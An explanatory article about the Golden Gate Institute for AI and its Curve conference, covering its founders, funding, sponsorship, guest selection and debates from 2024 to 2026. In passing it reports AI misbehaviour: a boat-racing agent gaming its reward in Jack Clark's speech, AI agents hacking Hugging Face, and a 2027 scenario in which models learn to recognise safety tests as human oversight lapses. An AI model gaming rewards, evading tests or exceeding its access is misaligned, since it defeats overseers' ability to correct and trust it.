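# The Golden Gate Institute for AI and The Curve conference

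## How the institute began, who runs it and who pays

The Golden Gate Institute for AI is a small nonprofit think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area. Steve Newman, Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman and Rachel Weinberg founded it in 2025. The institute runs The Curve, a yearly invitation-only conference in Berkeley on the largest questions about AI, and publishes a newsletter, Second Thoughts. On its website, the institute divides its work into "convenings" (meetings with a chosen topic and hand-picked participants) and "accessible analysis" (articles that lay out expert disputes for a broad audience).

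Many of those disputes are about timelines, estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. One such level is superintelligence, or AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Short timelines often depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. This is most likely to happen at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

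People who follow these questions fall roughly into camps. Safety advocates give priority to preventing severe harm, including the loss of human control over AI. Accelerationists want faster development and few restrictions. Sceptics doubt that AI will soon transform society or that it poses extreme risks. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists guests including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns of catastrophe; Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation; and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models. The labels are loose, and many guests fit none of them, including Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers.

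### The conference came first

Weinberg founded and ran the first Curve on 22–24 November 2024, months before the institute existed. The event's page for sponsors, The Curve's *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, described a conference for 150 people that would include "safety, slow down, open source, and progress advocates alike". It gave Weinberg's email address at the conference's own domain and mentioned no parent organisation. Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025), which announced the second edition, said that 220 people came to the first and that the event had partly inspired the institute.

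Weinberg already knew how to run this kind of event. The 2024 team page of Manifest, a forecasting festival in Berkeley, lists Weinberg as co-founder and software engineer at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. In *Manifesting Manifest*, Weinberg (2024) described a programme that went beyond prediction markets to include genomics and a staged argument over humanist and technological culture. Manifund co-hosted The Curve in 2025.

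Newman is a software entrepreneur who co-founded Writely, the start-up that became Google Docs, and then Scalyr, a data company that SentinelOne bought in 2021. The Roots of Progress Institute's biography, *Steve Newman*, credits him with eight start-ups and dates his interest in AI to the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. It also describes a nonprofit in preparation with the same two aims as the institute, productive discussion and readable explanation.

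Stinebrickner-Kauffman's background is in campaigning. According to Consumer Reports' *Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman*, she founded the corporate watchdog SumOfUs, now Ekō, in 2011 and ran it for six years. From 2020 to 2022 she was president of New Media Ventures, a nonprofit investor in progressive start-ups. She then founded AI Impact Lab, a consultancy that helps social-purpose organisations use generative AI.

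Newman announced the joint venture in Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, where he also renamed his existing newsletter, "Am I Stronger Yet?". He wrote that the first Curve took place "last November", before the institute existed, and he described *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, as new. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025), an entry in a directory of public-interest technology dated 15 May, names all three founders and gives 2025 as the founding year. This evidence places the announcement in the spring of 2025. Accounts that say the institute was founded in 2024 have confused its first year with the conference's.

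The founders are also easy to miscount, because *JOB* (Silbergeld, 2025), an advertisement of 27 October for the institute's first chief operating officer, names only Newman and Stinebrickner-Kauffman. It names them as the institute's leaders and is not meant to list its founders. The institute's home page still listed all three as the founding team in August 2026.

Their roles have shifted somewhat. The newsletter's "about" page lists Newman as chairman and president, Stinebrickner-Kauffman as chief executive and Weinberg as director of events. The 2026 conference site, Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, instead directs prospective sponsors to "Meghan, Director of The Curve". Weinberg, who created the conference, no longer appears as its contact. The site does not explain the change or give Weinberg's present position.

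### The case for putting rivals in a room

Newman's founding essay starts with two conflicting forecasts. *AI 2027*, whose authors include the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, projected superintelligence in as little as three years. Around the same time, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away" with two researchers from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is about as capable as humans at most intellectual tasks. Newman considered these two of the best sources on timelines, but he could not reconcile them, even after forty years in technology and with a large part of every day spent following AI.

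The forecasts conflict by more than the difference between three years and thirty, because the three-year forecast is for superintelligence and the thirty-year one is for human-level AI, which is weaker. Anyone who thinks human-level AI is thirty years off presumably expects superintelligence no sooner.

Newman argues that views on any other topic in AI are just as contradictory, because the questions are complex, change quickly and cut across many kinds of expertise. Needless restrictions could deprive the world of better health care and a personal tutor for every child, while neglect could lead to bioterrorism or mass surveillance. When experts talk past one another, Newman says, decision-makers cannot work out what to do, and they end up in unnecessary fights and make bad choices, such as failing to pass basic transparency measures.

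His explanation is that people live in bubbles, among others who share their field and their incentives, and that too little information passes between bubbles. The proposed remedy is to bring well-chosen people together to exchange information, and to share the results with everyone else through accessible analysis. Each activity is supposed to help the other, because the people building and studying AI are best placed to explain it and turn out to be willing when asked.

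The evidence in the essay is thin, as one would expect of an announcement. It is mainly praise from guests at the first Curve and a report that several smaller events also went well. The most useful item is a link to a guest's list of things he had changed his mind about after talking to people outside his usual circle, since the list, by Nathan Young, bears on whether anyone's views changed.

The diagnosis of isolation is also open to doubt. *AI 2027* and the Epoch interview were both public, so each side could study the other's reasoning without a conference. Isolation may explain why a senator's aide cannot reconcile them, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the forecasters themselves disagree. Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta and a guest of the institute, gives this doubt some support. In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), she wrote that "doomers and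 bloomers", those who fear AI as an existential threat and those who see extraordinary progress in it, often start from the same facts but disagree about pace, control and trust.

If that is right, more information will not close the gap. People at a meeting can still find the crux, the question whose answer would change someone's mind. In the essay, Newman promises something close to this, identifying the "fundamental questions that underlie disagreements". The institute also hopes, according to its website, that participants will "find common ground", which is a different goal. Two people who find their crux and learn that they are further apart than they had thought would still have achieved the first goal.

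The essay names four focus areas, and the home page carried the same four in August 2026:

- Timelines and capabilities: how fast AI will advance.
- Economic impacts: how fast businesses and people will adopt AI, what that will do to the economy, and how to spread the gains.
- Democracy and governance: how democratic and other key institutions must adapt.
- Realizing benefits: how to speed the adoption of useful applications.

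Loss of human control, which matters most to many safety advocates, has no heading of its own, although The Curve does take up risk.

### Grants and legal status

Silbergeld's advertisement for a chief operating officer is the fullest public account of the institute as an organisation. In October 2025 the institute had four staff and wanted more than ten by the end of 2026. It expected the new officer to manage an annual budget of $3–4 million and offered a salary of $150,000 to $225,000.

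At that point the institute was not a separate charity. It worked through a fiscal sponsor, Social Good Fund, a registered nonprofit with 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities. A fiscal sponsor receives tax-deductible gifts for a project and handles much of its legal and financial administration. According to Silbergeld's advertisement, the institute was due to become independent in the second half of 2026 or the first half of 2027, and the same job included helping to develop "a strong board of directors". It is therefore unclear from Newman's title of chairman who, if anyone, can overrule the founders.

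The only grant with a published amount and term comes from the Packard Foundation, a large Californian philanthropy. Packard Foundation's *Social Good Fund Inc* lists a grant of $450,000 in 2026 over 36 months, from the foundation's programme on democracy, rights and governance. The listed total of $1.33 million includes three other grants, which went to unrelated projects under the same sponsor. Packard gave the $450,000 as core support, so the institute can spend it on general running costs and doesn't owe a particular study or event in return. Spread evenly, the grant comes to $150,000 a year, at most a twentieth of the advertised budget.

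The sources of the rest of the institute's funding are not public, and neither are its accounts, its spending on the conference, its founders' pay or the members of any board. Fiscal sponsorship explains part of this, since a sponsored project generally files no tax return of its own and its money is counted in the sponsor's totals. A search for the institute's filings is likely to turn up ProPublica's entry for the *Golden Gate Institute*, a school with a similar name, which shows revenue of $4.28 million in 2024.

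### Tickets and sponsors

The conference brings in money of its own. For 2026 the institute charged by type of ticket and date of purchase:

| Ticket | Early bird | Regular | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $450 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Institutional | $750 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Supporter | $2,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |

The price covers seven meals and 24-hour access to the venue. The conference website offers discounts to guests who cannot afford the full price and, in rare cases, help with travel.

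Sponsors pay much more. An undated page from the Golden Gate Institute for AI offers one platinum package at $80,000, three gold at $40,000 each, four silver at $20,000 each and any number of bronze at $8,000 each. The platinum, gold and silver packages would bring in $280,000 if they all sold. The page gives an expected attendance of about 250 and lists Weinberg as the contact, which matches the plan for 2025, so the 2026 terms may differ. The standard package for the 2024 conference cost $10,000.

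Ticket income is probably of the same order as sponsorship. If 350 guests, the attendance in 2025, each paid the regular individual price for 2026, tickets would bring in $210,000. Together with the sponsorship, that is less than a sixth of a $3 million budget, before the costs of the event. An institute of the size in the advertisement has to rely mainly on grants and gifts, so the missing list of donors matters more than the ticket price.

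Still, the sponsorship packages raise a problem that the ticket prices do not, because they include conference sessions. Platinum sponsors get a prime-time session on the main stage, gold sponsors get one on a secondary stage, and silver sponsors get a session with no promised time. In all, eight sessions are for sale at a conference whose value depends on the organisers choosing speakers for what they can add. A company with a stake in AI regulation could pay for a prominent hour in front of legislators and journalists. The page does not say who picks the topic and speakers, whether the organisers can refuse them, or whether the audience learns that a sponsor paid for the session. Some sessions are not recorded, and some run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it, so an outsider could not always check what a sponsor did with the time.

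The institute says publicly that sponsorship lets people attend who otherwise could not. That is a decent reason, but it doesn't settle whether sponsors have influence. Logos and public thanks at least show who the larger sponsors are, and there is no public evidence that any sponsor has improperly influenced the programme. A short written rule giving the organisers the final say over sponsors' sessions, and requiring a label on each one, would address most of the concern.

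Neutrality depends on policy positions as well as funding. The institute calls itself nonpartisan, which rules out allegiance to a party but not positions on policy. CalMatters' database of California politics lists Steve Newman as an advocate affiliated with the institute who testified on 16 July 2025 on SB 53, a state bill on transparency at large AI developers. In his founding essay a few months earlier, he had treated inaction on transparency as a mistake caused by confusion, though some of the people the institute invites oppose such rules for considered reasons.

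## How The Curve chooses its guests and gets them talking

The Curve's organisers choose who can attend. They planned to invite the "vast majority" of guests to the 2024 conference, according to The Curve's page for sponsors. In 2025 they also advertised for applicants, with a form that took two to ten minutes. The 2026 website describes entry as "invitation only", but people can still apply, by deadlines tied to the ticket price, or recommend a colleague through a form. Those the organisers invite then have two weeks to buy a ticket.

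According to the Golden Gate Institute for AI, the guests expect AI to be transformative, are actively trying to shape its course, excel in their field, and are open to learning from one another. In the 2025 announcement, Second Thoughts had asked for constructive engagement in discourse instead of openness to learning. That is slightly less demanding, since a skilled debater can be constructive without intending to learn. Among people who meet these criteria, the organisers look for a mix of views, expertise and "spheres of influence". The conference site doesn't explain who chooses the guests or how many applicants the organisers turn down.

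The published speaker lists for the three conferences give an idea of the range:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Noam Brown (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind) |
| Government | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (US House of Representatives), Margaret Busse (Utah Department of Commerce) |
| Unions | April Verrett (Service Employees International Union), Lauren McFerran (AFL-CIO Technology Institute) |
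| Political right | Joe Allen (a writer for Steve Bannon's *War Room* when he came in 2025), Amy Kremer (Humans First) |
| Safety groups | Nick Beckstead (Secure AI Project), Hamza Chaudhry (Future of Life Institute) |
| Accelerationists and critics of regulation | Matt Perault (Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm), Neil Chilson (Abundance Institute) |
| Sceptics | Gary Marcus (New York University), Sayash Kapoor (Princeton) |

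The proportions are harder to judge, because the lists leave out most guests who aren't speakers. Of the almost ninety people listed on the 2026 conference site, ten work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and two come from unions. Marcus and Kapoor aren't listed, although the institute promised "many more to come".

The home page of the Golden Gate Institute for AI also lists Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, among the 2026 speakers. Soon after the 2025 conference, Krishnan published an account of his disagreements with the safety movement. Anton Leicht reported in *A Coalition For The Future* (2025) that one of Krishnan's requests was for more discussion of AI scenarios between people with short timelines and a comparative sceptic like Kapoor. The 2025 conference had included a three-hour session of that kind.

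### A weekend arranged for conversation

The conference runs from Friday afternoon to Sunday evening at Lighthaven. In *What I Saw Around The Curve* (2025), Eli Pariser described the venue as a "quirky cluster of houses" converted into small conference spaces. He found that the living-room scale of many sessions made them personal and informal. The organisers also set up nooks for conversation and keep the venue open late, so that people can continue a good discussion even when the next talk begins.

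The Curve's organizers even encourage guests to skip sessions. Misha Glouberman, a conference designer who has helped at The Curve, gives the reasoning on his website. He argues in *Gathering a group of high-impact people for a conference or retreat?* that most conferences exist to help people meet, yet their main activity, a lecture with everyone in one room, prevents it. Glouberman sells this kind of advice and offers no measurements, but the point is hard to dispute, since two people can sit side by side through a lecture without learning anything about each other.

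Sessions clash because The Curve has small rooms and a full programme. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI and worries a great deal about losing control of it, complained of hard choices in *Bending The Curve* (2025), his review of that year's conference. He missed a debate between the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and the journalist Timothy B. Lee on whether AI agents will be hard to control. He also missed Joe Allen on how the MAGA movement sees AI, and did not know about a tabletop exercise in which players act out a scenario like *AI 2027*.

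Guests who are free to skip sessions can also avoid arguments. Mowshowitz had decided to avoid debates about timelines unless they bore on a concrete question of strategy. When someone in a group of four proposed one, he said no, was outvoted and eventually left. His choice was sensible, since he knows those arguments well, but a conference meant to bring out disagreements loses something when its best-informed guests are tired of debating them.

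The organisers provide a roster to help guests find the people they most need to meet. Mowshowitz admitted afterwards that he should have looked at it. Guests can also use the roster to find allies as easily as opponents.

The sessions lean towards workshops, debates and fireside chats, which are informal interviews on stage. Most talks lead into an office hour, when the speaker stays to talk with anyone interested, so people can ask the follow-up questions that a short question period cuts off. These questions matter when the speaker and the listener hold very different views. Mowshowitz disagreed with much of a talk by Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union leader, and came away unsure what she had against Alpha School, a private school that relies on AI tutoring, apart from its smaller role for teachers.

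Guests supply part of the programme. For 2025 the organisers asked them to propose sessions, including sessions for someone else to run, and to show software, research posters or artwork at a demonstration fair. This brings in subjects the organisers would not have thought of, but a subject can get too little attention if few guests take it up. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had expected China's progress in open models, which anyone can download and run, to be a bigger topic in 2025. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve* (2025), he wrote that he had made it a large theme of his own talk and thought it "crazy" that the work had fallen to him as a side project.

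### What leaves the room

The institute records some sessions and posts the videos. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment in 2025, put the recording of his talk on his own site, on a page titled *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*. Because anyone can watch a posted talk and hold the speaker to it, speakers with an employer or voters to think of may stick to familiar positions on camera.

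The organisers run a separate track under the Chatham House Rule so that speakers can "go beyond their public positions". The technology journalist Casey Newton reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026) that several speakers at the 2026 conference had said we may want to limit how intelligent future AI systems can become. He thought the apparent agreement was newsworthy, but the rule prevented him from naming the speakers.

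Newton's readers can't tell how much the agreement means. It would be remarkable if the speakers included a lab executive and an investor who normally opposes regulation, but if they were all safety advocates, it would be close to what they already say in public. No one can ask the speakers later whether they still hold the view, or whether their companies act on it. The speakers gave few details, so Newton had to look for clues in public statements, such as a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

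The Rule doesn't guarantee candour either. Mowshowitz attended two sessions under it in 2025. He learned some new things at one, on the European Union's code of practice for frontier AI. At the other, on AI policy in the US executive branch, everyone was "diplomatic and careful", and criticism of current policy stayed implicit. The Rule hides a speaker's identity from outsiders, but the people in the room still know who spoke, and their opinion may matter most to an official.

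*What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that much of the conference operated under the Rule, and it offers to add the name of any speaker who wanted credit. The organisers could do something similar by asking all speakers afterwards which of their remarks could be attributed to them. That would still protect speakers while giving outsiders something to check.

Journalists apply like everyone else and wear a press badge by default, so other guests know whom they are talking to. Reporters get to hear conversations that they would rarely hear otherwise. But the organisers choose who covers the event, and some of those people also take part in it. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the newsletter Transformer, moderated the closing talk in 2025 and disclosed his role when he wrote about it in Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* (2025). Newton, who was listed as a speaker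 in 2026, disclosed in his column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

### The pin board

At the 2025 conference, guests could mark their opinions with pins on boards, which give a little evidence of what the selected guests believed. On one board, they could mark where AI belongs on a "technological Richter scale", which ranks inventions by how much they change the world. The car, electricity and the internet rank in the high 8s. Fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press rank at about 9, and a 10 is comparable to the rise of the human species.

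Guests placed dozens of pins. Most were around 10, a handful were around 9, and a few were above 10. The lowest was a single pin in the high 8s. Mowshowitz took it for one person's vote, but the board's organiser commented under the article that it was one of three starter pins, placed at 8, 9 and 10 to show guests that they could add their own. The organiser had expected some people to go lower, but no guest put AI as low as electricity or the internet.

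This is a stronger consensus than the admission criteria require. Electricity was transformative, so a person who rates AI at 8 meets the condition. Still, the board was informal and voluntary, and an unknown share of the guests added pins. People could see the existing pins before adding theirs, and the starter pins may have led them to think sensible answers began at 8.

The board also seems to be missing at least one well-known opinion. Kapoor, who came to the conference, co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that treats AI as comparable to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. His view presumably belongs in the 8s, where no guest left a pin. He probably never used the board, and other guests with similar views may not have either.

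### Whether the criteria keep out the sceptics

Anyone who thinks AI is mostly a financial bubble or a modestly useful office tool fails the first criterion. So the guests debate how soon AI will transform the world and what to do about it, with nobody there to argue that it won't. Transformer called The Curve a conference of "the most AGI-focused people around", and Hashim wrote that leaving it felt like coming back from the Moon. The guests were asking whether democracy could survive an AI boom, at a time when people outside were asking if an AI crash would bring down the market.

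Lambert, who is confident that there will be no singularity, meaning a runaway acceleration of progress, made the complaint more precise in Interconnects. He wrote that "everyone here is totally convinced that AGI is coming soon" and that hardly anyone talked about how the models work. In many debates, people argued about the dates in *AI 2027* but accepted its sequence of events, in which AI first automates the engineers who run experiments and then automates research itself. If he is right, the conference can miss a crux even with both sides present, because they may disagree about whether that sequence will happen at all.

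Mowshowitz attended the same conference and saw the opposite. By his account, speakers in many sessions on jobs, privacy, democracy and economic growth assumed, without saying so, that AI would stop improving not far from its present level. The two reports can be reconciled because Lambert spent the weekend debating timelines while Mowshowitz avoided those debates, so they met different parts of the crowd. The sessions Mowshowitz describes count against the charge that everyone expected AGI soon. But their speakers mostly assumed slow progress without stating or defending that view, which made it hard to challenge.

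Marcus and Kapoor attended, which partly answers the objection, and Hashim also noted that some sceptics were there. But neither Marcus nor Kapoor holds the view that the first criterion excludes. Marcus can doubt language models and still expect a great deal from AI eventually. Pariser came away thinking that people often misread Kapoor's "normal technology" position, and that its supporters expect much faster change than most people who don't follow AI closely.

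Some people also stay away by choice. Pariser reported that union leaders at the 2025 conference faced criticism from their own members for dealing with AI companies at all. Changing the admission criteria would not bring in critics who consider attendance a concession.

There is a reasonable case for the filter, because a meeting about how to steer a powerful technology would get little done if every session had to begin by establishing that the technology is powerful. The guests still have plenty to disagree about. Leicht found deep distrust among them, and many had been on opposite sides of the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. But the organisers give up the chance to test the premise that AI is powerful, which many voters and legislators doubt.

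Bringing opponents together doesn't ensure that they argue. One guest in 2025, who writes under the name Deepfates, told people that he worked for a "rogue AI" and was building technology to spread autonomous agents. People responded with "polite confusion". Mowshowitz believed that Deepfates was content for AIs to end up in charge, an outcome that many other guests were trying to prevent, and concluded that some strong disagreements "didn't get discussed". He thought polite confusion was about the best response Deepfates could have hoped for. A reader of the article disagreed and suggested that someone should have asked Deepfates for his reasons, then for the reasons behind those, and then given him the counterarguments.

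## What happened at the conferences of 2024, 2025 and 2026

More people came to The Curve in both 2024 and 2025 than the organisers had planned for. Pariser put the attendance for 2026 at "a few hundred".

| Dates | Host | Planned | Attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 November 2024 | Rachel Weinberg | 150 | 220 |
| 3–5 October 2025 | Golden Gate Institute for AI, with Manifund | 250 | about 350 |
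| 2–4 October 2026 | Golden Gate Institute for AI | – | a few hundred |

### 2024: safety advocates and accelerationists

The first Curve took place less than two months after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. A year later, Zvi Mowshowitz remembered the conference as a contest between accelerationists and people worried about catastrophe. They argued about how much progress to give up for how much safety. At that time, he recalled, people still often claimed that AI would matter less than the internet.

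One debate was about liability, or who should pay when an AI model causes harm. Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, took part. Supporters of broad liability argue that developers who have to pay for damage will look for the right precautions without a regulator specifying them. Opponents reply that developers can't foresee what strangers will do with a general-purpose model, so the threat of lawsuits would mostly discourage them from releasing one. The disagreement is partly factual, because people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about how well developers can predict and prevent misuse.

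It is harder to establish what guests took away from such exchanges. Dave Kasten, an AI policy consultant, said in a testimonial that Second Thoughts published that he now understood "in much more detail" the views of Ball, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Daniel Kokotajlo. He didn't say he agreed with any of them more than before. Nathan Young's list of changed opinions is better evidence because it covers specific beliefs. But Young is one guest, and someone who writes such a list is probably more willing than most to change his mind. The list also doesn't show whether the people he talked to changed their minds.

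### 2025: Washington comes to Berkeley

By the second conference, Ball had joined and left the White House science office, and the guests had changed. Nathan Lambert described them in Interconnects as "a mix of DC and SF types". Former advisers to Presidents Biden and Trump shared a session, and other guests told Pariser that it was friendly and that the advisers largely agreed. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from the San Francisco Peninsula, predicted that Congress would pass some form of federal preemption, a national law that overrides state rules on AI.

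Mowshowitz found that accelerationists and people worried about AI now mostly got along. He thought this was because hardly any of the measures with a chance of passing forced a choice between progress and safety. If so, they got along more because of politics outside the conference than because of anything they had learned from each other.

The best evidence that the conference clarified a disagreement comes from a session in which Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, set out what they agreed on. According to Pariser, both thought that the coding tasks AI can complete alone might quadruple in size within a year, and that AI revenue might reach $60–70 billion in 2026. Both also saw a wide gap between progress in the lab and real-world use. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thinks is a long way off,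 if it ever happens.

A careful reader could have found that crux in their published work, but the session also showed that the two camps expected much the same from the following year. Faster coding and rising revenue in 2026 would therefore not show that either camp was right, though people often cite such things as proof of short timelines. Observers would have to look at whether AI was speeding up AI research itself.

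Lambert had a similar conversation over dinner with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Lambert expects AI to take over the work of research engineers, who implement and test ideas, within three to seven years. He doubts that it will fully replace AI researchers within five to ten. Greenblatt tried to restate Lambert's reasoning: better tools would speed up the work, but the difficulty of adding computing power would cancel out the gain, so progress would feel steady instead of explosive.

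Lambert thought Greenblatt's summary of his view left something out. He also expects models to slow their own development by becoming more complicated, as they come to need more tools, more elaborate serving systems and products built around them. Greenblatt's attempt to summarise him had brought out this premise, and a reader who commented on Lambert's article questioned it, arguing that AI may be especially good at the tedious engineering work that complexity creates, which would leave ideas and computing power as the bottlenecks.

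Neither exchange shows how common such conversations were. Lambert and Mowshowitz came away with opposite impressions of how many guests expected AI to automate AI research, though Mowshowitz accepted that there was wide agreement among those debating short timelines. Pariser reported a general sense that recursive self-improvement was still perhaps a few years away, or perhaps much longer.

All three reported honestly on the sessions they chose to attend. But many sessions ran at once, so no guest could see the whole conference, and nobody counted opinions on this question. Eyewitness accounts are therefore poor evidence of what "everyone" thought, though they are fairly good evidence of what a particular speaker said.

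### Jack Clark's speech and the White House

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and at the time its head of policy, gave the closing talk and published the text on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, we turn on the light and find real creatures, though many people would like to believe they are only clothes. Pariser remembered the shapes as "monsters", which is harsher than Clark's description of creatures that people might understand, make peace with and tame.

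The optimism in the title is about how far the technology will go. After a decade of watching new abilities appear as companies used more computing power, Clark saw no technical obstacle ahead. The fear comes from how developers make these systems, which he described as "more akin to something grown than something made".

He gave several reasons for it. Anthropic's latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of situational awareness than earlier ones, and sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. Clark also recalled an experiment from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. An AI agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same high-score barrel instead of finishing the race, because this earned more points, even though its boat repeatedly caught fire. Clark thinks language models trained to be helpful have the same problem, because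 the score used in training only roughly matches what people want. Finally, AI was already writing some of the code for its successors. He called this stage "AI that improves bits of the next AI", and said it was not yet self-improving AI.

After the talk, someone asked Clark whether his argument depends on AI being conscious. He said it doesn't, because situational awareness is a symptom of complex processes that nobody can fully explain or predict, whether or not the system has inner experience.

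He wanted AI companies to spend less time persuading people of particular dangers and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He also urged the public to force companies to disclose more, including economic data for people worried about jobs and details of misaligned behaviour for people worried about losing control.

According to Pariser, the first question from the audience was why Clark was building something he feared so much. Clark answered that a company at the frontier can see the dangers early, make them public and prompt the regulation that is needed. He admitted that the company could soon face lawsuits over the harms it exposed, and suggested legal protection for companies that report on themselves. Pariser thought Clark was sincere, but compared the plan to founding Shell in order to reveal what oil does to the climate. He also doubted that investors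 who supply around $100 billion would let the company put its mission first.

The speech soon drew a much less friendly response. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), published by Bloomberg on 14 October, reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had replied to a post by Clark by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage, usually at the expense of competitors. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

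Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei had published a long rebuttal that used Vice President JD Vance's words against Sacks. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm Greylock has a stake in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys".

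In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He saw a real disagreement about the technology. Sacks believed that AI was improving gradually in a competitive market and that the predictions of disaster had failed, but Clark thought it was too early to say so because AI might learn to improve itself.

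That is close to the central disagreement between Kapoor and Kokotajlo, but Sacks made the argument about motives instead. Albergotti's verdict doesn't fully rebut him, since a sincere company can still profit from the rules it asks for. Clark also said in the speech that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which could feed suspicion. But the charge of capture needs evidence that the rules would cost smaller competitors more than they cost Anthropic. Transparency rules like those in California's SB 53 are aimed at large developers, so they fall mainly on Anthropic and its biggest rivals.

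Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, was still making the same accusation. Outside the conference, a speech asking for transparency was taken as more evidence of bad faith. At the conference itself, however, Sabrina Ross of Meta had found transparency popular with both sides, according to Second Thoughts, because pessimists want early signs of danger and optimists want people to trust the technology.

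### Two coalitions that pull apart

In comments that Second Thoughts collected after the weekend, Clark mentioned "horseshoe theory", the idea that the two ends of the political spectrum are closer to each other than to the centre. He had noticed that Bay Area alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, and the hard right both worry that AI might damage society so badly that companies should be very careful about how they deploy it. He thought the two groups could form a coalition. Attendees were interested in hearing from the right, and Pariser reported that the most crowded session in 2025 was an interview with Joe Allen of *War Room*, who opposes much of AI from an apocalyptic Christian point of view.

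Leicht argued for a different alliance, between safety advocates and accelerationists. In private conversations, guests spent much of their time on a "grand bargain" in which safety advocates would get federal safety rules for the most capable models and accelerationists would get federal preemption of the state laws they dislike. Leicht reported that few of the people he talked to would have refused the deal if they could have enacted it. He wanted both camps to act quickly, because he expected AI politics to get uglier from 2026 and feared that they would lose influence to people with less interest in the details.

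Distrust was the main obstacle. Each side suspected the other of wanting to cheat, and some people wondered whether they could get more by cheating first. Leicht advised both sides not to make beating the other a main goal of policy. A few weeks later, he wrote that a public call to prohibit superintelligence had confirmed many observers' fears about the safety movement, while angry posts about Anthropic and SB 53 had made others doubt that accelerationists would compromise. But Sriram Krishnan's conciliatory post, and the replies from safety advocates, gave him some hope.

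Leicht and Clark each found a different kind of common ground at the conference, but safety advocates would struggle to join both coalitions. Leicht wanted his to oppose "growing technosceptical forces", which fairly describes the people Clark thought alignment researchers could work with. A deal to speed up AI under federal rules would alienate Allen's listeners, and an alliance with those listeners would confirm what accelerationists already suspect.

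### 2026: limits on intelligence

The mood at the third conference was darker. Pariser found it warm and chatty on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath. Earlier in the year, AI agents run by OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. One lab leader said at the conference that the incident had made him substantially more worried about labs losing control of their systems. Newton also attributed the new urgency to recent posts by OpenAI and Anthropic about their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

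The idea that most struck Newton that weekend was the limit on intelligence that unnamed speakers had suggested under the Chatham House Rule. Taken far enough, such a limit would amount to a ban on superintelligence. As examples, he said governments or labs could restrict the use of frontier models for AI research, cap the computing power a system can use or the number of copies it can run, or stop labs from releasing models above a certain level of ability.

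He acknowledged the difficulties openly. Nobody has agreed how to define or measure "intelligence" for this purpose, and the idea matters only if current methods can lead to superintelligence. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because the means to enforce such limits don't exist, no single lab or country could impose them alone, and the US government actively opposes them. Newton's connection to Anthropic through his fiancé is relevant because Amodei had publicly argued for pacing AI development. The connection doesn't make his report unreliable, but another reporter's account of the same sessions would be useful.

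Pariser heard much the same anxiety at a panel on recursive self-improvement, which began with a scenario for 2027. Early in the year, AI agents write most of the code at a lab while humans design the experiments. By the middle of the year, the agents run most of the experiments and humans read summaries, and by the end the agents set the research agenda. Meanwhile, models learn to recognise safety tests and human reviewers stop saying no, though nobody ever decides to hand over control.

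Most of the people Pariser talked to seemed to accept this timetable, and thought the cycle would begin in earnest within three to six months (between January and April 2027) unless something changed. A friend of his at a major lab said the labs had plans for controlling their systems for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan after that.

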